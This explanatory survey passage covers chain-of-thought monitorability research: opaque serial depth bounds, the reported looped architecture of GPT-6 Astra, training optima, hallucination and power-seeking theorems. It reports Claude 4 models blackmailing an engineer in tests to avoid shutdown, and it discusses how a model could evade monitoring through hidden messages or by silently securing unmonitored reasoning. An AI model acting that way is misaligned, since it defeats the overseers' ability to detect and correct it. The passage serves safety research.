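Dhoot replicated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues in which models answered questions that came with hints. Eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, without needing to write out any reasoning. When a hint took real calculation to use, they wrote the calculation down. This step looks necessary, but it isn't clear that the architecture requires it. A short calculation probably takes far fewer successive steps than a modern transformer can do without writing anything down, so these models may have written it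 out only because they hadn't been trained to do it silently. In that case, more training could remove the need to write it out without any change to the architecture.

### Opaque serial depth

Researchers can calculate how much room a model has to reason without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do between two interpretable points. For a chatbot, these points are normally the tokens.

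To measure length, they draw the network as a graph of elementary operations, much like a Boolean circuit except that the wires carry numbers. An operation either combines two numbers (by adding them, say, or taking the larger) or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. Each operation counts as one step. The depth of a network that computes the function $f_\theta$ is

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{G}\ \max_{p \,\in\, G}\ \text{length}(p),$$

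where $p$ is a path through the graph $G$, and $G$ can be any graph that computes $f_\theta$ with a number of operations at most polynomial in the number of weights. The limit on size excludes giant lookup tables, which list the right output for every possible input and could make a long computation look shallow.

Finding the shallowest graph is probably intractable. But any graph that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own sequence of operations is one such graph. The algorithm starts at an interpretable output and works backwards, stopping wherever it reaches another interpretable point. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest total among the operations that feed into it. The bound is the largest total from any starting point.

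An operation on many numbers has to be split into operations on pairs. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the first step adds four pairs in parallel, the second adds the two pairs of results, and the third adds the last pair. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

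- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. Units in the same layer compute in parallel, so widening a layer adds few steps. If both hidden layers had eight units, each of the two sums would take one more step and the total would be 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four units instead would raise the total from 9 to 13.

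They then did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Bound at the longest text the model supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

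The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text raises the bound by 8 steps for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that reads a model's code and computes a bound in a few seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses shortcuts such as folding the addition of a constant into a sum the network already computes. The program needs the architecture but not the weights, so a developer can run it before training, and the bound will hold for whatever weights training produces. For a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, it gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The two models also have different numbers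 of layers, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the mixture-of-experts design.

### How the depth grows in other designs

The bound is most informative for comparing designs that differ a lot. The table shows how it grows with the number of layers $L$, the length $D$ of the vectors, the number of tokens $T$ and the number of reasoning steps $T_{\text{cot}}$. The last column is only an illustration, which leaves out constant factors and assumes a model with 50 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, a text of 131,072 tokens and 10,000 reasoning steps.

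| Design | Growth of the bound | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 1,450 |
| Network with recurrent layers | $(L+T)\log D$ | 1.6 million |
| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ | 14.5 million |
| Model with black-box memory | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | None |

Each layer of a standard transformer adds up numbers within a vector of length $D$, which takes about $\log D$ sequential steps, and across $T$ positions, which takes about $\log T$. A recurrent layer passes a state from each token to the next, so a chain of computation can run through the whole text within one layer. The depth therefore grows with $T$ rather than $\log T$.

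With continuous latent reasoning, the model ends each reasoning step by feeding its final vector straight back in as the next input instead of picking a token, so the depths of all the steps add up. The figure in the table assumes that nobody can read these vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this might be wrong, since researchers can sometimes translate such vectors into words.

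With black-box memory, the chain of unreadable steps can grow for as long as the model is in use, because the model can store vectors, read them back in a later conversation, process them further and store the result. Memory made of readable text adds nothing to the opaque depth. This includes the memory tool described earlier, which keeps ordinary files, although that tool does break the guarantee that the chatbot forgets.

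### What the bound leaves open

These figures are all upper limits. Gemma 3 27B can do at most 11,662 successive operations between two tokens, but it may do far fewer, so comparing two models' limits doesn't show which does more hidden reasoning.

A ceiling makes a model safer only if dangerous reasoning has to exceed it, and the calculation can't show that it does. There is some theoretical support for the idea. Under widely believed conjectures, graphs whose depth grows only with the logarithm of a problem's size can't solve a standard planning problem in which an agent chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. But like the earlier complexity bounds, this result doesn't give the problem size at which a particular model would run out of depth.

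Experts disagree about how low a bound must be to be useful. A September 2026 post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, collects some of their views. Fabien Roger had proposed that an AI still reasons mainly in text if no more than 100,000 successive operations happen between readable points. Roger counts about 400 for one pass through GPT-3, so a model could repeat that pass 250 times and still meet the standard. Roger evidently counts in larger units than Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose bound for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B is 4,490, so the figures aren't comparable. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks limits of this sort are far too loose. The complexity theorists Irving had consulted so far agreed that a bound on depth has to be very low before it rules out much.

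According to the post, escaping oversight may also take less depth than one might expect. A misbehaving model would only need to work out silently how to get some unmonitored thinking time. It could then work out the rest of its plan in writing, at whatever length it liked.

Before the algorithm can run, someone has to decide which points in the computation count as "interpretable", meaning readable, and the graph doesn't settle this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test the finished model, for example by adding a hint to some prompts and seeing whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell which prompts had it. The other is to ask what training optimised the tokens for. A base model lowers its loss by using words as people use them, which makes the ordinary meaning of its words close to an objective-entailed property. Reinforcement learning adds a separate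 incentive by rewarding a chain of thought for leading to right answers, whether or not a person can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that this incentive has so far shaped the text less than pretraining has, but they say that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change that.

The depth calculation can't reveal such a change because it gives the same bound for every transformer with the same architecture, whether the model has random weights, reasons in plain English, or reasons in a private code made of English words. Such a code is at least possible, since theorists have shown that transformers can support hidden messages that no monitor could detect.

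### A depth that a developer can settle before training

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, try to take the judgement about readability out of the calculation. They replace it with rules about how the developer builds and trains the model. They call a point in the computation *natural-language-rooted* if it meets three conditions:

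- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, which may be text, code, images or sound.
- Virtually every output the model can produce there is a token that got its meaning from pretraining, or a marker with a plain meaning, such as "end of text".
- The developer hasn't changed the model so that it treats these outputs as some other kind of data.

Continuous latent reasoning fails the second condition because a vector isn't a token. A scheme that gives the model new, meaningless tokens to think with also fails it. The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer could train a model that reasons in vectors to encode each vector as a string of English words. The output would look like a chain of thought but would be a transcription of the vectors.

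Sheffield and colleagues also rule out any training that sends the gradient, which the optimiser uses to adjust the weights, back through the point. In ordinary training, the random choice of a token interrupts the gradient. Reinforcement learning can make a whole token more or less likely, but it can't shift a token slightly in whatever direction works best for the layers that process it next. Without that interruption, many small shifts could add up to a representation that corresponds to nothing in human language.

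A model's NLS depth is the longest path between two natural-language-rooted points. A fixed limit of $10^{26}$ operations replaces the polynomial limit on the size of the graph. That is too few operations for a lookup table of every six-token prompt, if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens.

These conditions all concern the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer will deploy the model. A developer can therefore work out the NLS depth before training starts, and it will be the same for every run of the recipe. Sheffield and colleagues see this as the main advantage over direct tests of monitorability, which require a finished model and a debatable choice of tasks and prompts.

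NLS depth does not reflect what post-training does to the text. Suppose reinforcement learning with a length penalty pushes a model to abbreviate its reasoning until nobody can follow it. The tokens still count as rooted in natural language, because their meanings began there, so the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they wanted to separate today's models from designs that would be much worse, and they saw no clear line between harmless and harmful amounts of reinforcement learning. They recommend that developers report NLS depth alongside direct tests.

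Training on a deep model's outputs might teach a shallow model skills it couldn't have learned by itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. The shallow model's NLS depth wouldn't change to reflect them, so Sheffield and colleagues ask developers to disclose when they train on another model's outputs.

They find that NLS depth in models with public weights mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They expect this slow growth to continue as long as developers stay with standard transformers. A design that carried unreadable vectors along the whole text could increase NLS depth enormously.

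### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The first version of that paper appeared on Redwood's blog on 10 September 2026, during a public argument about depth. On 1 September, the technology publication The Information had reported that OpenAI built its next model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person who knew about the model's development.

A model with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. If the block has depth $d$ and runs $r$ times, it contributes $rd$ to the opaque depth. The loop stays within a single token and passes nothing between tokens that an ordinary transformer wouldn't, so the opaque depth doesn't grow with the length of the text, whereas in a recurrent network it does. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so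 concerned about it?* that the design attracts companies because a smaller and cheaper model can perform like a larger one.

The report drew immediate criticism. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, said that if it was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some critics feared that companies would race to build deeper and deeper loops. Others thought no company should give up any monitorability for performance, however little.

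Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within hours that the depth of the company's frontier models, Astra included, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny the looping. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it to keep the model's reasoning readable, according to Fortune (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki was among the researchers who had asked developers, in Korbak et al. (2025), to report changes of this kind.

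Greenblatt welcomed the figure but replied that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. This objection seems right as far as it goes. Training fixes the number of layers in an ordinary transformer, and adding more afterwards takes further work, whereas $r$ in a looped transformer may be a number in a settings file. The limit on depth would then depend on how OpenAI runs the model, much as whether a chatbot keeps memory turned out to depend on the software around it.

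Running more loops would matter only if they improved the model's reasoning, which depends on training. The evidence is mixed. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written literature survey. According to the survey, Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, trained with an average of 32 loops and could make use of 64. In another group's experiments, a model's performance became unpredictable once it ran more loops than it had trained with. The largest looped model in the survey, with 20 billion weights, uses only two, apparently because more loops weren't worth the computing power. The post's guess is that Astra uses three or four.

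Sceptics thought from the start that the alarm was misplaced. Raschka argues that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a company would get the same effect by making its model bigger. This is hard to dispute if the two models have the same depth. The post accepts the argument but still treats loops as more worrying because they can be cheaper to train. A very deep ordinary transformer is slow and expensive to train, whereas a developer could train a looped one cheaply with few loops and add more later.

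A factor of two may also be less reassuring than it sounds. The post cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning, where length is the time a person would take. If that ratio held throughout, a model with twice the layers could do tasks about six times as long. The author isn't confident in the 1.3, which comes from comparing open models that differ in other ways too, and expects loops to help less than new layers would. Still, the estimate suggests that depth is a poor measure of unwritten reasoning, and that OpenAI could have answered more of the criticism by publishing how well Astra reasons without writing.

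There is less disagreement about the wider trend. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening across frontier models.

### What each part of the recipe contributes

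In the same statement, Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture, and promised to explain them. OpenAI published the explanation on 10 November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It breaks the problem down by pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and measures two proxies for monitorability.

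One measure is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought. The better it does, the less it needs to write its reasoning down. The other measure is controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to. A controllable model could in principle hide reasoning by leaving it out.

The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability. OpenAI had measured controllability in March 2026 by giving 13 reasoning models instructions about how to write their reasoning and counting how often they complied. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often noted in their chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. More post-training was associated with lower controllability in OpenAI's tests, whereas the November study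 found that reinforcement learning can raise it. Both results could be true if the effect depends on what the reinforcement learning rewards. If so, a developer can't assume that a new training recipe will leave controllability as low as the last one did.

Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ here is the average loss per token. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning, and calls on all frontier labs to publish the relationship for their own models.

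A correlation across models doesn't show that lower perplexity is the cause, because base models with lower perplexity also tend to be bigger and deeper. But a better-trained network plausibly makes fuller use of the steps it has. A bound on depth wouldn't reveal this change, because the bound stays the same while the model does more within it. Developers couldn't easily avoid the effect either, since pretraining aims to lower perplexity. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

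## What the training objective fixes and what it leaves open

Pretraining can lower perplexity only to a floor, because some uncertainty about the next token is inherent in the text. A model that reached this floor would have every property the pretraining objective entails, regardless of its random seed. Reinforcement learning also has an optimum, which can be derived with a few lines of algebra, but it depends on the base model.

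### Why pretraining leads to true frequencies

Take one context, meaning the text so far. Let $p(x)$ be the real frequency with which token $x$ comes next, and $q(x)$ the probability the model gives it. The expected loss, known as cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

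The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't involve the model, so training can't change it. The other term in the loss, the KL divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. Since $\log t \le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$, we have $-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p\log(q/p) \le \sum_x (q-p) = 0$. The divergence is therefore never negative and is zero only when $q=p$, so the loss has a single minimum, where the model predicts the true frequencies.

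In the earlier example, where the next token is "yes" 70% of the time, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.611. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 90% has an expected loss of 0.765, and the difference of 0.154 is the divergence. The full training loss averages over contexts in proportion to how often they occur, so a context that never occurs does not affect it.

Real models don't match every true frequency, but they can still be calibrated. A model is calibrated if 40% of the things it gives a 40% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. This is a weaker property, since even a forecaster who always gives the long-run average has it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its loss. If things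 it rates at 70% happen 60% of the time, changing every 70% to 60% would lower the loss. A model can therefore be far from the optimum and still be calibrated, provided training has left no relabelling that would lower its loss.

Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, can be badly calibrated even at its lowest possible loss, because the curve is the wrong shape for some data. A large neural network can adjust its outputs more flexibly, which may be why many are calibrated even though no one trained them for it.

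In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration extends from single tokens to whole answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and compared the share of the largest group with how often it was right. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that wrote out a chain of thought first. The researchers propose that a model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will give, so it can't make this adjustment when it has to work out the answer as it writes.

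### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that a calibrated model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know".

Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. The recognition test is half true statements from the training distribution and half random false ones. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Then

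$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the real text. For facts that follow no pattern and weren't in the training data, no model can do better than chance on the test, so the test error is close to one half and the bound on err is close to 100%.

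Birthdays are the standard example. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears there only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of one-offs in a sample is roughly the chance that the next draw will be something new. So about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people the model has never read about, and it can only guess. With $N$ training examples and a share $\text{sr}$ of one-offs, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability,

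$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. For a perfectly calibrated model and one-offs of 20%, this guarantees an error rate of about 18% with 100 million examples, but only 8% with a million.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact is random, independent of the others, and can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher when the text has mistakes or facts can be worded in several ways. The most important assumption is that $\delta$ is small. They justify it by showing that $\delta$ is the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If training has reached a point where this scaling no longer lowers the loss, $\delta$ is zero.

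The training objective entails calibration, and a base model's false statements come from calibration combined with facts missing from the training sample. The objective does not strictly entail false statements, because a model that exactly matched the distribution of error-free text would never make one. But learning that distribution would take an impractical amount of data.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that language models don't have to hallucinate. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", makes no mistakes. The bound doesn't apply to this program because it is badly calibrated. It replies "I don't know" about any birthday missing from its database, whereas ordinary text about birthdays mostly gives dates. Post-training could push a model towards this behavior. They argue that it often doesn't because the usual tests give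 a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose including a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$ the deduction is 9 points, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

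According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Vempala's version of the bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probability is spread over facts. The argument for the bound is strongest for obscure facts with many possible wrong answers, which is also where people notice the problem.

### What reinforcement learning aims at

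In reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities for whole answers are called its policy, $\pi(y|x)$, for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In the classic recipe, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that training started from:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

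The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a few answers that exploit mistakes in the reward, as the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the whole objective into

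$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this formula in much the same way and builds a training method on it. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists and control theorists had used the same form long before, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

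Suppose a base model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. Refusal gets a reward of 1, compliance gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights are $0.9\times e^0 = 0.9$ for compliance and $0.1\times e^2 = 0.739$ for refusal, so even a perfectly trained model refuses only $0.739/1.639$, or about 45%, of the time. Always refusing scores $1-0.5\ln 10 = -0.15$, which is lower than both the 0.10 for leaving the base model unchanged and the 0.25 for the optimal policy.

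The optimal policy always depends on the reference model, which here is the base model. If a different base model had refused half the time, the same reward and $\beta$ would have led to refusal 88% of the time. When two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities exactly as it was in the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The objective therefore determines how the optimal policy relates to the base model. Even if training solves the objective perfectly, the trained model inherits whatever was particular to the base model, including anything that its pretraining seed decided.

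A smaller $\beta$ makes the rewarded answer more likely. In the first example, $\beta=0.23$ would raise refusal to 90%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with rewards of only 0 and 1, as $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its unrewarded answers filtered out. Even in this limit, the rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities from the base model.

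### Training stops short of the optimum

These results describe the best possible model, which training might not find and some architectures cannot represent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, an older design that predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model can use only the words "out of", so it has to give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. If the two prompts are equally common, it gets at least half of the answers wrong.

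Dymetman gives a small example from reinforcement learning. A model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward if the first and last are the same, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy spreads its probability over all nine. But the architecture makes the third token depend only on the second, so the model can't represent that policy. At $\beta=0.2$, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. A richer model that could have represented the optimum also collapsed when $\beta$ was small enough, so the optimiser alone can cause the collapse.

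Developers can sometimes measure how far training fell short of the optimum. In the refusal example, the best possible score is 0.247. If a trained policy scores 0.20, the shortfall of 0.047 equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, so its divergence from the optimum is 0.094. To calculate the best score for a 0-or-1 reward, a developer needs only the share of the base model's answers that earn the reward, which they can estimate by sampling. The shortfall is harder to measure in pretraining because nobody knows the entropy of web text, so a loss of 2.0 could be close to the minimum or well above it. Claims about calibration don't depend on knowing that minimum, because they require only that no easy improvements remain.

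### The optimum covers only the training distribution

Prompts that never occur in training have no weight in the objective, so a model can respond to them in any way and still be optimal. Anthropic encountered a practical version of this problem with its Claude 4 models, some of which blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in the tests they acted on their own with software tools.

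In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, but its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

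However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. It did raise the test score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have overestimated how safe the model had become. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Examples less similar to the test worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model also did better in an older version of the audit. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate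 was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original models failed because, where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Two results support this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And when they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, before a generic round of chat training, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The fallback resembles the role of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula, but the formula doesn't require it. On a prompt outside the training distribution, the formula penalizes neither reverting to the base model nor extending the lesson of safety training. Only experiments can show which happens, and the evidence here comes from one company's models and a limited set of scenarios.

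### Many models reach the same loss

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave underspecification its usual definition in machine learning. A training recipe is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new examples from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on inputs from outside that distribution.

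Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training objective and what the developer wants. Such a conflict arose in a medical dataset where doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helps predict the label, so the best model for that data has to use it, and the objective leads every well-trained model to the same fault. With underspecification, a good model and a bad one have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on something the developer never thought about, such as the random seed.

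D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 5 days, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair, and about 15% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the starting guess determined the forecast, and some forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude.

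They found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on distorted ones.

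Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random starting weights of the last training stage. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of them in detail. Their calibration was nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different for a fifth type. We would expect this from the earlier derivation, since the loss enforces calibration only on the kind of data used to compute it. A similar test on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between models for some skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most of them.

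In the language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on each of two tasks, one of which was rating how similar two sentences are. The 100 models fine-tuned on this task agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed greatly in how far they relied on gender stereotypes, for example by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between this bias and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed contributed to these differences.

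This is consistent with the proof that cross-entropy has a single minimum. Models that reached it would make the same predictions on every context in the training distribution and could differ only on other contexts. Other objectives constrain the model less. Some recent recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty, and Dymetman points out that with a 0-or-1 reward there are then infinitely many optimal policies. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies among all the correct answers, so which one training produces depends on where it starts and how the optimiser updates the model.

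### Do optimal policies seek power?

A well-known argument for AI risk relies on properties of optimal policies, so all three gaps apply to it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proves that, in many environments, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps its options open and avoids shutdown.

The setting is a world with finitely many states, where an agent moves between states and a reward function gives each one a value. Suppose the agent can either switch itself off, which is one final state, or go on to a junction that leads to three other final states. If four different rewards are assigned to the four final states in every possible order, the best final state lies beyond the junction in three quarters of the assignments, and in those the optimal policy stays on. The general theorems use the same kind of counting. When the futures that one action allows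 include a copy of the futures that another allows, the first action is optimal for most ways of arranging the rewards.

Power here means the ability to do well under many different reward functions. If each final state's reward is random between 0 and 1, an agent at the junction gets 0.75 on average, and one that is switched off gets 0.5. The theorems depend on the structure of the environment and are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads to more power than another without being optimal more often.

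The usual objection is that training need not produce an optimal policy, or one that pursues reward at all. Reward is a number the optimiser uses to adjust the weights. A policy could score well in training through habits that happened to earn reward, and agents trained on the same reward can learn different goals. If no training episode offered a chance to resist shutdown, the objective doesn't determine what the policy would do if it had one. The KL penalty also matters, because the optimal policy in the refusal example chose the highest-reward answer less than half the time. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, so a result about "most reward functions" may not apply to the ones they use.

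*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says the prediction of power-seeking applies to learned policies "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does not require optimality. It covers any decision-maker whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, and many others that a change of parameters can redirect from one outcome to another.

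Suppose an agent often makes mistakes, choosing each of the four final states with probability proportional to $e^u$, where $u$ is the state's utility, and the utilities are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If being switched off has utility 3, the agent chooses it 64% of the time. If it has utility 2, 1 or 0, the agent chooses it 24%, 9% or 3% of the time, respectively. So the agent usually stays on in three of the four cases, even though it is never optimal.

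This answers the part of the objection about optimality. It doesn't show that a trained network chooses by comparing outcomes, or that changing its reward in training would redirect it in the way the theorem requires. A chatbot that accepts shutdown because its training data contained many examples of doing so may not be weighing outcomes at all, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether a particular model weighs outcomes depends on its training run, and researchers have to test the model to find out.

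## How much changes when only the random seed changes

Repeating a training run with a new seed shows how much of the resulting model depended on chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias* for small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They added nine runs at each size to an existing one, for a total of fifty runs of 143,000 steps each. The seed set both the starting weights and how the software shuffled documents and packed them into training sequences, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

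### Fifty runs

With two exceptions, models of the same size ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. A simple classifier could identify parts of speech, names and other linguistic information from the models' internal vectors about equally well whatever the seed. The models also learned this information at about the same points in training.

Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

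$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

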